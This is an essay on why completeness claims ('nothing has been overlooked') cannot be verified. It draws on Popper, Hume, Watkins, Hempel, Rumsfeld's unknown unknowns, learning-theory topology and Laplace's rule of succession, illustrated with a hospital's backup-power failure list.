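# Why no one can confirm that nothing has been overlooked: existential claims, falsifiability and unknown unknowns

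## What it means to say that nothing has been overlooked

A completeness claim is the statement that a list includes every way something can go wrong. People who approve a bridge design or an evacuation plan tend to rely on such a claim, usually without writing it down. Philosophers of science, logicians and statisticians have long argued about what could justify one. These claims are difficult to justify because they concern things nobody has observed and, in the hardest cases, things nobody has thought of.

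Take a hospital with a plan for backup power. When the grid fails, batteries carry the operating theatres for a few seconds, two diesel generators start, and a transfer switch moves the building over to them. The hospital's engineers have listed twelve ways in which this can fail:

1. A generator does not start.
2. A generator overheats under load.
3. The building draws more power than the generators can supply.
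4. One generator is away for repair when the outage comes.
5. The fuel tank runs dry.
6. The diesel has gone bad in storage.
7. Fuel trucks cannot reach the site.
8. The transfer switch sticks.
9. The switch works, but one ward turns out not to be on the backup circuit.
10. The batteries are flat.
11. Floodwater reaches the generator room.
12. Nobody on the night shift knows how to start the system by hand.

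Each entry is a failure mode, a way in which a plan, model or system can go wrong. The engineers have an answer for each, such as a monthly test or a contract with a second fuel supplier. Suppose all twelve answers are good. A member of the hospital's board then asks whether there is anything else, and the engineers say there is not. An inspector can measure the batteries and look into the tank, but the engineers' reply is about failure modes missing from the list, and there is no particular place to look for those.

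### The form of the claim

Write F(x) for "x is a failure mode of the plan" and L(x) for "x is on the list". The engineers' reply is then

∀x (F(x) → L(x))

or in words: for every x, if x is a failure mode, then x is on the list. A "for every" statement is false exactly when it has a counterexample, and the only counterexample to "if F, then L" is something that is F and is not L. The denial of the completeness claim is therefore

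∃x (F(x) ∧ ¬L(x))

which is to say that some failure mode is not on the list. This is an existential statement: it is true if there is at least one thing of the kind described, and it leaves open what that thing is.

The completeness claim can also take a negative form, since "All As are X" is equivalent to "No A is not-X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of the conservation of energy, which can be restated as "There is no perpetual motion machine". Similarly, calling the hospital's list complete denies that a certain kind of thing exists, although it sounds like a remark about the list.

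The arrow in the formula runs in only one direction, so a complete list may include entries that could never happen. Writing "any other cause" on line thirteen would make the claim true, but nobody can order a spare part for "any other cause" or train the night shift to deal with it. For the claim to be worth making, each entry has to describe its failure mode well enough for somebody to look for it or guard against it.

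### Proof, probability and action

The board member's question combines three questions that are better kept separate. Can the engineers prove that the list is complete? If not, can they at least show that it is probably complete? Can the hospital act well without knowing whether it is?

We verify a statement by deducing it from accepted observations, and we falsify it by deducing its denial from them. Suppose a software update locks the controllers of both generators at once, and the engineers trace the blackout to it. Their discovery falsifies the completeness claim and verifies its denial.

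In the philosophy of science, evidence confirms a statement if it raises the statement's probability without proving it, even if the rise is small. This is weaker than the everyday sense, in which confirming that a list is complete settles the matter. The probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. An engineer might give the completeness claim a prior of 0.5 and, after a year of uneventful tests, a posterior of 0.6. The tests have then confirmed the claim, although the engineer still gives it a 0.4 probability of being false.

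No observation can refute the denial of the completeness claim, because however often the generators start, and whatever the engineers inspect, the results are consistent with there being a failure mode that the engineers have not yet met. No number of observations can therefore verify the completeness claim. This applies the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that one can verify a bare existence claim but never refute it. Philosophers and statisticians disagree on the separate question of whether observation can confirm the completeness claim.

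The question remains open even after the claim is falsified. Once the engineers add the software fault, they have thirteen entries and a new claim that the list is complete, so the board member can ask again whether there is anything else.

Much confusion comes from failing to separate whether the claim that nothing has been overlooked can be proved, how probable it is, and whether to act on it. Someone who learns that the claim can't be proved may conclude that the plan is worthless, though hospitals have always run on plans that nobody could prove complete. Others make the opposite mistake and conclude from a good test record that nothing is missing, when at most the record makes that more likely.

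### Hume's problem

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of a 1748 book, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. People whom bread has nourished expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Pure reasoning cannot establish this expectation, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the loaf will not nourish them. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is the assumption that needs support. Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. On her reconstruction, no a priori argument can establish the principle, because its negation is not a contradiction, and any empirical argument for it is circular. Hume still accepted the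 authority of experience, and wrote that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute it. He thought this authority rests on custom, because after enough repetition the mind comes to expect more of the same.

In the familiar version of the problem, however many white swans a person has seen, the next may be black. Europeans regarded black swans as mythical until they came across them in Australia, as Nouraie recounts in *White Crows, Black Swans, and the Trouble with Inductive Logic*. The link with Hume is looser than most people suppose. He seldom used the word "induction", and according to *How We Came to Think David Hume Wrote about Induction* he would be surprised to have the swan problem attributed to him. Philosophers began to treat the justification of induction as a distinct problem only in the twentieth century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of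 Induction*; in 1926 C. D. Broad called it the skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic. The swan example applies to the hospital because "all swans are white" and "all failure modes are on the list" have the same logical form.

Hume's argument also applies to probable conclusions. If every argument from experience presupposes uniformity, then so does an argument from a clean test record to the conclusion that the list is probably complete. Henderson describes one family of replies, whose defenders concede that no a priori reasoning shows that the next loaf will nourish, but try to show a priori that it very likely will. Bertrand Russell defended a probable conclusion of this kind about swans. Someone who had seen a great many white swans might soundly argue that all swans were probably white, and the existence of black swans would not discredit the argument, since improbable things do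 happen. Russell added that someone who knows how much colour varies within animal species has reason to distrust an induction about colour in particular. By the same reasoning, a hospital that knows how often new control software malfunctions has reason to distrust its list on that subject, even after a year without trouble.

In one respect, the hospital's engineers faced a harder problem than people who had only ever seen white swans. Those people could still imagine a black swan and could have said what to look for, but the engineers had not imagined the software fault before it happened.

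### Unknown unknowns

The popular name for what those engineers lacked, "unknown unknowns", comes from a Pentagon press briefing on 12 February 2002. A journalist asked Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, about reports that there was no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld reprints and explains his reply in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, which takes its title from the episode. Known knowns are facts that people know. Known unknowns are gaps in their knowledge that they know about, and his example is the extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme. "But there are also unknown unknowns", he told the journalists, "the ones we don't know we don't know".

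The hospital has both kinds of unknown. Its engineers may not know how long diesel keeps in their tank, but they are aware of that gap. Bad fuel is entry six, and a laboratory can test a sample. The software fault was an unknown unknown until the night of the blackout.

Rumsfeld's reply answered a question about missing evidence, which people who quote it often forget. He had met the same problem in the late 1990s on a commission on ballistic missile threats, where he heard a variant of the phrase from William Graham, a former head of NASA. Some intelligence briefers, he writes, took their lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened, and some foreign missile programmes later proved more advanced than they had thought. In remarks at NATO headquarters in June 2002, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Defense Secretary Rumsfeld Press Conference, June 6* (2002),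 he said that intelligence services had sometimes learned of a significant event only years after it happened, in some cases thirteen years. He then said that the maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" was "basically saying the same thing in a different way" as his point about unknown unknowns.

Failing to find a known unknown is not quite the same as failing to think of an unknown unknown. Whether Iraq was linked to the terrorists was a known unknown. The journalist had just described the link, so intelligence agencies could search for it, and the significance of finding nothing depended on how good the search was. Nobody can deliberately search for an unknown unknown, because nobody can describe it. A hospital that inspects its transfer switch and finds no fault has to decide how far to trust the inspection, but its engineers haven't inspected anything when they try to think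 of a thirteenth failure mode and can't.

In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Michael Smithson also distinguishes false convictions from matters of which people are completely unaware. If the engineers believe that the batteries last ten minutes when they really last two, they hold a false conviction about an item already in the plan. A failure mode that nobody assessing the plan has thought of is a case of complete unawareness. The plan could therefore fail even if the list were complete, because one of the twelve answers was wrong.

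An unconsidered failure mode can involve only familiar things. In the comments on his essay, Smithson agrees with a reader that many unknown unknowns are unforeseen relations between familiar things, and gives the example of medicines that researchers test separately and patients take together. The hospital plans to use a second fuel supplier if its tank runs empty. If that supplier's depot is on the same flood plain as the hospital, one flood can stop both the generators and the deliveries, even though the list covers floods and fuel separately.

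Engineers and defence contractors were using the phrase more than thirty years before the briefing. Jonathan Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to 1969 Senate hearings on weapons prices. By then, people in the trade had already shortened it to "unk-unk". He also reported a possible use from 1950 in a social work journal, but could not confirm it. He defined it more plainly than Rumsfeld did, as an unknown "that nobody's even thought of yet". David Barnhart, another member of the list, pointed out that what is unknown to one group may be known to another. For example, the maker of the hospital's generators may already know about the software fault.

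The contractors had a financial reason to care about the distinction. Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, who took part in a 1968 industry study, argued that a firm could estimate the cost of the technical problems it foresaw with considerable precision, but could not estimate the cost of "unanticipated unknowns" at all. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, gives the example of the C-5A transport aircraft, which needed new beryllium brakes after the standard carbon or alloy steel ones proved inadequate. Gilbert Fitzhugh, who chaired a presidential panel on defence, told a Senate committee in the early 1970s that research engineers can plan for some unknowns from experience, but that there always seem to be surprises as well (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place a price on an unknown*, 2021).

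Contractors had an interest in saying this, since an unforeseeable problem is a convenient excuse for a late and expensive aircraft. But the record gives them some support. Every project in the industry's review had needed substantial technical revision during engineering development, and the OSD Historical Office itself concludes that a series of unanticipated unknowns made realistic target prices almost impossible to negotiate.

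The same history includes an early answer to how to act without a complete list. In the 1950s the armed services often began producing a weapon before they had finished developing it, which saved time only if the first tests brought no great surprises. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, objected that this took too little account of the uncertainty in development. Critics recommended starting with broad specifications, making decisions in sequence, pursuing several competing approaches in the early stages, and testing the equipment as soon as possible. A project manager could follow this advice without knowing what the next surprise would be.

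## Popper's argument that existence claims can be verified but not refuted

Popper (1959) made the argument in two short sections of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, a book on what separates empirical science from other kinds of thought. He proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation could refute it. The book first appeared in German in 1934, and he added some of the most relevant remarks in footnotes to the English edition.

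### Strict and numerical universality

Popper distinguishes two kinds of universal statement. His example of a numerically universal statement is that no human being now living on the earth is taller than eight feet. These people are a finite group, and with enough time somebody could measure them all, so the statement is short for a very long list of statements about individuals. His example of a strictly universal statement is that a harmonic oscillator, which is anything that swings like a weight on an ideal spring, never has less than a certain amount of energy. This statement covers every place and every time, so no finite list of measured oscillators can replace it. Formal logic writes both statements in the same way, with "for every x" at the front, and Popper thought that this hides the difference between them.

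Popper did not think anyone could prove that the laws of science are strict. If the world lasted only a limited time and held a limited number of oscillators, even the statement about oscillators would be shorthand for a list of statements about individual ones. He treated the choice between a strict law and such a list as a convention. He recommended reading laws as strict, because verifying one would mean examining every event to which it applies, which nobody could do.

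### Why no observation contradicts "there are white ravens"

Popper next considers statements that contain general terms such as "raven" and "black" but no names of particular people, places or dates. He calls "all ravens are black" strictly universal and "there are black ravens", which is true if at least one exists, strictly existential. As with the hospital's list, denying a strictly universal statement gives a strictly existential one, and vice versa.

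Every law can therefore be written as a "there is not" statement. The conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine", and the hypothesis of the elementary electric charge becomes "there is no electric charge that is not a multiple of the elementary charge". Popper compares laws in this form to prohibitions, and a single breach refutes such a law. Suppose physicists accept that a perpetual motion machine is running in a certain workshop on a certain day. It follows deductively that there is a perpetual motion machine, and so that the law is false. Popper calls a report of this kind, with the form "there is a so-and-so in region k", a basic statement.

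The same procedure cannot refute "there are white ravens". A black raven in Vienna is consistent with there being a white one in Graz, and so are ten thousand black ravens or a forest with no ravens. Refuting the claim would require showing that no raven anywhere, at any time, is white. No finite set of observations can show that, because nobody can search the whole world to establish that a thing does not exist, has never existed and never will.

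Nobody can verify a strictly universal statement, because that would take a search of the whole world for exceptions, just as refuting an existence claim would take a search of the whole world for an instance. Popper calls both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can settle them in one direction only. Finding a white raven verifies "there are white ravens" and falsifies "no ravens are white".

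### Where the asymmetry comes from

Popper remarks that the logic itself is symmetrical. Whatever verifies a statement falsifies its denial, so replacing a statement with its denial only swaps the words "verify" and "falsify". In 1934 he concluded that only his criterion of science produces an asymmetry, because it admits universal statements and excludes existential ones.

In a footnote to the English edition, Popper partly retracts this. He writes that readers should not take the word "only" too seriously. If scientists test their statements against singular ones, meaning reports about particular places and times, then universal statements can only be falsified and existential statements can only be verified. This account is more accurate. The asymmetry arises because each observation covers one place and time, so it doesn't depend on how anyone defines science. An inspector with no opinion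 about what counts as science can discover a thirteenth failure mode in the hospital's plan but can't observe that none exists.

Refutation in this sense is a relation between statements. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, calls falsifiability "a purely logical affair", separate from whether scientists would accept a result as a refutation. In practice, they have to decide whether to believe a reported result, since instruments go wrong and observers make mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper likened this decision to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and may later overturn.

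People can also save a universal statement from a good counterexample by changing what its words mean. After the blackout, the hospital's engineers could say that the software fault had been on the list all along, under entry one, "a generator does not start". Popper admitted that such escapes are always logically possible, and made it a rule of scientific method to exclude them. Under that rule, the engineers would have to settle what each entry covers before a blackout, because otherwise no blackout could count against their list.

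### Existence claims that observation can refute

According to Mongin's *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?*, the usual reading of Popper ties the asymmetry to an infinite universe of discourse. Anyone can refute "There is a raven in this room now" by looking round the room, because the claim concerns a very small part of the universe. Watkins, a self-described convinced Popperian, calls such claims circumscribed existential statements in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957) and holds that they are refutable at least in principle.

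Watkins shows that an existence claim gives less reason to expect a sighting as the region it covers grows. If there is a mermaid in a region that an explorer can search completely, the explorer is certain to see her. If the region grows until the explorer can search only a random tenth of it, the probability drops to 0.1, and it keeps dropping as the region grows further. Watkins concludes that once the region is infinite and has no boundary, the claim that a mermaid exists gives no reason to expect to see one. His figures assume a single mermaid. If mermaids were common everywhere, an explorer would expect to meet one even in an infinite ocean, but "there are mermaids" is true whether there is one or a billion, so the claim alone supports no expectation either way.

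Even when an existence claim is limited to a particular place, refuting it takes more work than verifying it. A glance at a raven on the bookcase is enough to verify that there is a raven in the room, but refuting the claim requires searching the whole room, including behind the bookcase.

Most existence claims in ordinary life have unstated limits. Someone who tells a friend that coelacanths exist, when the friend thought them extinct, means that they live in the ocean today. Watkins points out that a coastguard who reported only that ships in distress exist would be doing the job badly. A limit in time can make an existence claim refutable, just as a limit in space can. If a researcher claims that three years of hard work will produce a cure for some disease, three years of hard work without a cure refute that claim, but no number of failures can refute the claim that a cure exists. Watkins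 does not think the researcher who persists is always foolish, since stubbornness sometimes produces more science than sensibly giving up.

An existence claim with no limits can still contribute to a testable theory. Popper's example is hafnium, element 72. The periodic table implied that the element existed, but on Popper's account every attempt to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Chemists then knew what to look for. The universal statements in Bohr's theory connected "there is an element 72" with particular things that a chemist could observe or fail to observe. Popper added the word "isolated" to the English edition to make clear that an existential statement is never falsifiable in isolation, but together with other statements it may make the whole theory easier to test.

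The hospital could use the same remedy. The claim "There is a fault somewhere in the controllers' software" gives a technician no specific test to run. Suppose the manufacturer's theory is that both controllers lock whenever the mains fail during an update. A technician can test this by starting an update and cutting the mains. If the generators start, either the theory is wrong or something else in the test went wrong, and the manufacturer has a specific result to explain.

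### Claims that observation can neither verify nor refute

After a blackout, people often say that every failure has some warning sign. With F(x) for "x is a failure" and W(y, x) for "y is a warning sign of x", the claim is

∀x (F(x) → ∃y W(y, x))

or in words: for every failure there is something that was a warning sign of it. Watkins calls statements of this form "all-and-some" statements. Verifying this one would mean examining every failure there will ever be. Refuting it would take one failure that had no warning sign at all, and an investigator who finds none may have overlooked a hum in the transformer or a line in a log that nobody kept. The "all" blocks verification and the "some" blocks refutation.

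Watkins discusses the philosopher Carl Hempel's example, "every substance is soluble in some solvent". Chemists support this statement each time they dissolve something, but a substance that resists every liquid in the laboratory does not count against it, because somebody may find a solvent tomorrow. Watkins compares such doctrines to the claim that a house is haunted. People can take a rustle in the night as evidence for the ghost without taking a quiet night as evidence against it, since ghosts are often said to be invisible. He puts determinism in the same class. If an event seems to follow no law, a determinist can always reply that the law exists but nobody has found it yet.

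Some all-and-some statements are testable, however, because their "there is" has a bound. Watkins contrasts "everybody has a mother" with "everybody has a soul-mate somewhere". A person was once joined to their mother by an umbilical cord, so an investigator knows where to look and could in principle find that somebody came from a test tube instead. Nobody knows where to look for a soul-mate. Popper makes the same point in a footnote about a tossed penny, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. "Every 1 is followed immediately by a 0" is an all-and-some statement, and two 1s in a row refute it. "Every 1 is followed at some time by a 0" is irrefutable because it sets no limit on how late the 0 may come.

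The hospital's claim would be refutable if it were bounded. "In the 24 hours before any generator failure, the control panel shows a temperature alarm" still contains both an "all" and a "some", but one failure with no such alarm in the previous 24 hours would refute it.

Hempel (1958) pointed out in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* that some mixed statements become falsifiable in a wider sense when combined with a further hypothesis. Suppose the engineers also hold that every warning sign leaves an entry in the controller's log within a day. Together, the two claims imply that every failure has an entry in the log. One failure without an entry shows that at least one of the claims is false, but not which one, so the engineers could give up the assumption about the log and keep their claim about warning signs.

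Hempel also held that evidence can count against "every substance has a solvent". On his theory of confirmation, evidence disconfirms a statement if it confirms the statement's denial. But evidence can disconfirm a statement in this sense without contradicting it, so Hempel could be right even if no observation refutes the claim about solvents.

### Two objections

Popper's criterion places "there are white ravens" outside empirical science, among the statements he calls metaphysical. Critics found this perverse, because a statement that somebody could verify by catching a bird seems clearly empirical. Hempel complained, in a passage that Watkins quotes, that the criterion severely limits the forms a scientific hypothesis may take.

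Popper used falsifiability to separate two kinds of meaningful statement, and never held that existence claims are meaningless. In *Conjectures and Refutations* he answered the charge that his view was perverse with the example of a claim that some Latin verse, properly recited, makes the Devil appear. No observation could show this claim to be false, so people who class it as empirical have no empirical grounds for rejecting it, whereas Popper could reject it on other grounds. According to Watkins, Popper had looked for a scientific theory consisting only of a bare existence claim, but every candidate he found, such as the claim that hafnium exists, turned out to be part of a larger testable theory. Watkins knew of nobody who had found one. Hempel merely asserted that such hypotheses exist, and Watkins notes that this assertion is itself a bare existence claim.

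These replies explain why Popper called only refutable claims "empirical", but a critic can still use the word for any claim that observation can verify. The choice doesn't affect what the hospital's engineers can establish or refute.

The philosopher David Stove also objected to restating laws as denials of existence. In *Popper on Scientific Statements*, Stove (1978) observed that "there are no non-black ravens" and "there are no black ravens" are consistent, since both are true if there are no ravens. He argued that two statements that only deny existence can never be inconsistent, because anything inconsistent with such a denial must assert that something exists. This is a problem for Popper because, if every law of nature only denies existence, no law can contradict another, although scientists constantly treat theories as rivals.

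Popper had already granted the logical point. He notes in a footnote in his book that "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" do not contradict each other, and together imply only that there are no swans. He can reply that scientists never use laws alone. If we also observe a swan on the pond, one law implies that it is white and the other that it is black, so they cannot both be true. Stove is right about the bare statements, but his objection matters little as long as theories come with some assumption about what exists.

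His point has a practical use because completeness claims are also mere denials. Suppose the hospital's insurer has its own list of nine failure modes, seven of which are among the engineers' twelve, and each side maintains that its list is complete. Both claims are true if every real failure mode is among the seven that the lists share. They conflict only when somebody establishes that a failure mode found on just one of the lists is real. If floodwater can reach the generator room and the insurer has not listed it, the insurer's claim is false. Comparing the lists can suggest which failure modes to investigate, but settling the dispute requires investigating them.

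### Open and closed sets

Learning theory, which studies what a method of inquiry can and cannot achieve in principle, gives the argument a general form. This form uses a little topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and boundaries. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) sets it out as follows.

If the hospital inspected its system every month forever, an inspector could write 1 for each month in which the inspection found a failure mode missing from the original list, and 0 for every other month. A possible world would then be an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. After n months, the inspector has seen only the first n digits. If w is the true sequence, [w|n] is the set of all sequences that begin with the same n digits as w. These are the worlds that the inspector cannot yet rule out.

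A hypothesis is a set of worlds, namely those in which it is true. The record verifies a hypothesis H at month n if every world in [w|n] belongs to H. H is *open* if this happens sooner or later in every world where H is true:

for every w in H there is some n such that [w|n] ⊆ H.

Genin and Kelly define a verifier for H as a method that never draws a false conclusion and that settles on H exactly when H is true. Such a method exists if and only if H is open. A hypothesis is refutable if its denial is verifiable. A *closed* set is one whose complement is open, so the refutable hypotheses are the closed sets. A hypothesis is decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable.

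Take the hypothesis that some inspection will turn up an unlisted failure mode. If it is true, there is a first 1, say in month 40. Every sequence that shares those 40 digits also contains a 1, so the record verifies the hypothesis at month 40, and the hypothesis is therefore open. Its denial is true in only one world, the one where every digit is 0. After 40 months of 0s, the inspector cannot rule out a 1 in month 41, and the same is true after 40,000 months. No finite record verifies the denial, so it is closed but not open.

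| Hypothesis | Can a finite record verify it? | Can a finite record refute it? | Kind of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some inspection finds an unlisted failure mode | Yes | No | Open |
| No inspection ever finds one | No | Yes | Closed |
| However many inspections have passed, a later one finds another | No | No | Neither |
| None of the first twelve inspections finds one | Yes | Yes | Both |

The third hypothesis has the all-and-some form. Any finite record could be followed by 0s for ever or by a 1 every spring, so observation can neither verify nor refute the hypothesis.

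Genin and Kelly also describe a method for someone willing to risk a mistake. An engineer can conclude "always 0" on the first day and hold to it until a 1 appears. If the conclusion is true, the engineer believes the truth from the start and never gives it up. This is verification in the limit, and its weakness is that the engineer can never tell that the conclusion is safe.

Statistical data seem to raise a new difficulty, because a random sample is often consistent with every hypothesis. Even a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. Genin and Kelly therefore allow a small chance of error. They call a hypothesis verifiable in chance if, for any limit on the probability of error, however small, some method stays within that limit and, if the hypothesis is true, accepts it with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses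 are again the open sets of a suitable topology. The hypothesis that a coin's bias is exactly 0.5 is refutable in this sense but not verifiable, because the biases 0.51, 0.501 and so on come arbitrarily close to 0.5. According to *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference*, the textbook warning against believing a null hypothesis such as "the bias is exactly 0.5" has the same basis as refusing to infer "always 0" from a run of 0s.

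The model understates the inspector's difficulty in one respect. "No inspection ever finds an unlisted failure mode" is a weaker claim than "there is no unlisted failure mode". A fault that appears only in a kind of storm that never comes will produce a 0 at every inspection, so the claim that the list is complete will be false but never refuted. Popper's argument shows only that a counterexample, once found and accepted, is enough to refute a universal statement, not that one will be found for every false universal statement.

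### One building and one year

The hospital's completeness claim concerns one plan for one building, so in Popper's terms it looks much more like the statement about people under eight feet than like a law about oscillators. If the board further limits the claim to the coming calendar year, whether observation can verify it depends on which of two things the board means.

It may mean that no failure of an unlisted kind will happen in this building this year. This is a claim about events in a small region of space and time, like the fourth hypothesis in the table. The engineers can verify it by going through the year's outages one by one, if their records are good enough for them to know that they missed none. The board wanted to know in January, but the engineers can't finish this check until 31 December.

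Or the board may mean that there is no unlisted way the plan could fail this year. This is the actual completeness claim, since a plan can have a failure mode that never occurs. Suppose the software fault locks the controllers only in outages longer than six hours, and the year's longest outage lasts two hours. Then no unlisted failure happens, even though the fault is in the building all year. Limiting the claim to one place and time does not limit the circumstances the plan might meet, and a year's records cover only those that arose.

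The engineers can limit the circumstances as well. If the transfer switch has three positions and each of the two generators is either running or stopped, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and a technician can try them all in an afternoon. "The plan works in all twelve" is numerically universal, and the technician can verify that it held that afternoon. To conclude that nothing has been overlooked, the engineers also need the claim that nothing besides those three settings, such as the age of the software or the length of the outage, affects whether the plan works.

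## Whether an unbroken record can make a universal claim probable

Suppose the hospital's engineers cut the mains and start the backup system 1,000 times, and nothing outside their list of failure modes ever goes wrong. A trial counts as a failure only if it reveals a failure mode that is not on the list, and "never fails" means that no trial ever will, however many are run. The record doesn't prove that the system never fails, but most people would say it makes the claim more probable. Popper denied this, because he held that a law about an infinite domain has probability zero and that no number of successes raises it.

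If the list is complete, the system never fails in this sense. The probability that the list is complete therefore cannot be higher than the probability that the system never fails in this sense, and if the second probability is zero, so is the first.

### The regress argument

Popper begins *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* by asking what permits anyone to infer a universal statement from observed cases. The inference needs a rule, which he calls a principle of induction. This rule cannot be a truth of logic, since inductions would then be deductions and there would be no problem to solve. It must be a claim about the world that could be false, so it needs to be justified. Justifying it on the grounds that inductions have usually worked is itself an induction, which needs a higher-order principle. That principle needs another above it, and so on without end.

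Philosophers usually present Hume's problem of induction as a circle. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, uses Popper's drafts from the early 1930s to explain why Popper preferred a regress. Russell had examined sentences that refer to themselves, such as "this sentence is false", and had proposed a logical language that excludes them. Popper did not want anyone to dismiss his argument as another case of vicious self-reference, so he gave each principle of induction its own level.

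Like Hume's circle, the regress threatens even conclusions that are only probable. An engineer who gives "never fails" a probability of 0.99 because of 1,000 clean trials relies on a principle that connects records of that length with probabilities that high, and that principle needs justification too. Calling the principle merely probable does not help, because its probability then needs justification. Popper saw only one other way out, which was to accept a principle a priori, and he did not think Kant's attempt to do so had succeeded.

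The argument shows how hard it is to justify induction from the ground up, but clean trials may still raise the probability of "never fails", because a method can work even if nobody can justify it without assuming something similar. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science whom Popper quotes as an opponent, accepted Hume's criticism and recommended induction anyway. He compared the scientist to a man fishing in an uncharted part of the sea, who does not know whether there are fish but will catch none unless he casts his net. Norton objects that the fisherman may be giving up a chance to find food elsewhere, so whether he should cast the net depends on what he could gain or lose in each case.

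### The proof that laws have probability zero

Popper gave a mathematical argument in an appendix to the English edition. Write aᵢ for "trial i succeeds", aⁿ for "the first n trials all succeed" and a for "every trial succeeds". The probability of a is the limit of the probability of aⁿ as n grows:

P(a) = lim P(aⁿ)

If success and failure are equally likely and the trials are independent, the probability of an unbroken record of n successes, P(aⁿ), is 1/2ⁿ. It is below 0.001 for ten trials and tends to zero as n grows. The limit is the same for any fixed probability of success below one. If each trial succeeds with probability 0.999, for example, the probability of an unbroken record is 0.37 for 1,000 trials and 0.00005 for 10,000.

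Evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior probability is zero. By the definition of conditional probability, P(a | b) = P(a and b)/P(b), and "a and b" cannot be more probable than a. So if P(a) is zero, P(a | b) is also zero for any evidence b with a nonzero probability.

The proof depends on assuming that the trials are independent, which Langtry states as a premise in a step-by-step reconstruction. If they are independent, the results of earlier trials make no difference to the probability of the next one, so after 1,000 successes the engineers should be exactly as unsure of trial 1,001 as they were of trial 1. Assuming independence therefore already assumes that nothing about the future can be learned from the record. Langtry remarks that one might have expected Popper to question the premise in order to avoid the zero result.

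Popper defended the assumption that trials are independent. He argued that treating one trial as relevant to another before there is any evidence amounts to assuming something like a causal connection between them, which is a claim about the world that pure logic cannot supply. He also denied that independence makes learning impossible. On his account, scientists learn by finding out which theories survive severe attempts to refute them. He called this survival corroboration, and held that a theory's corroboration can grow while its probability stays at zero.

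Corroboration describes how a theory has done so far, but the hospital's board wants to know whether to rely on the generators next winter. Norton cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon's objection that falsificationism gives nobody a reason to act on a prediction, because it offers no grounds for thinking the underlying theory is even likely to be true.

Philosophers still dispute the proof's other assumptions. In *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, Contessa argues that two of its three assumptions do not hold in general. *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006) replies that Popper's case does not depend on an infinite universe. Popper wrote that any sufficiently large universe gives nearly the same result, as the figure for 10,000 trials illustrates.

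### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had used a calculation that does allow learning from a record. Suppose the system has some fixed but unknown success rate θ, between 0 and 1, and that every value of θ is equally likely at the outset. Given θ, the probability of n successes in a row is θⁿ. Averaging this over all values of θ gives

∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n+1)

The same formula gives 1/(n+m+1) for n+m successes in a row. Dividing this by 1/(n+1) gives the probability that the next m trials all succeed, given that the first n did:

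P(next m succeed | first n succeeded) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

For one further trial (m = 1), the probability of success is (n+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1,000 clean trials, the probability that the next one succeeds is 1,001/1,002, or 0.999. The probability that the next thousand all succeed is 0.50, and for the next million it is 0.001. The probability tends to zero as m grows without limit.

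Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Lee and Pawitan (2020) recount in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* that he took the world to be about 6,000 years old, or 2,190,000 sunrises, which gives a probability of 0.9999995 that the sun will rise tomorrow. In 1918 C. D. Broad showed that on the same assumptions the probability that it will always rise is zero, however many sunrises people have seen.

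The zero comes from the uniform prior, which spreads its probability over all success rates and puts none on the single value θ = 1. Laplace meant this prior to express complete ignorance, but it rules out "never fails" before the first trial. Lee and Pawitan cite an interpretation by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, on which a person with a uniform prior knows as much as someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and who therefore could not believe that the system never fails.

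### The spell and the next instance

If a universal statement has probability zero, its denial, which is an existence claim, has probability one. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, illustrated this consequence with his example of the Latin verse that summons the Devil.

Popper was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis as a logical probability. Popper argued that in an infinite universe, Carnap's theory gives the claim that such a verse exists a degree of confirmation of 1, which no observation could lower, not even a thousand years of reciting Latin without result. A law of physics would have a degree of confirmation of 0, even if it had passed every test.

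The claim that some trial will eventually reveal an unlisted failure mode is an existence claim of the same sort. On Popper's calculation its probability is also 1, and 1,000 clean trials do not reduce it. An engineer who used this calculation to tell the board that a failure is certain would also have to be certain that the Devil exists, because the calculation gives both claims the same probability.

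Popper thought the spell claim was false, and concluded that a high probability does not make a statement worth accepting. Others can conclude instead that something is wrong with a method that gives every law a probability of 0 and every unlimited existence claim a probability of 1.

Carnap knew that his theory gave laws zero confirmation. He suggested measuring a law's reliability by the probability of its next instance, and argued that people can make predictions without using laws at all. For the hospital, using that measure is like reporting the 0.999 probability for the next trial and leaving out the 0.001 probability for the next million.

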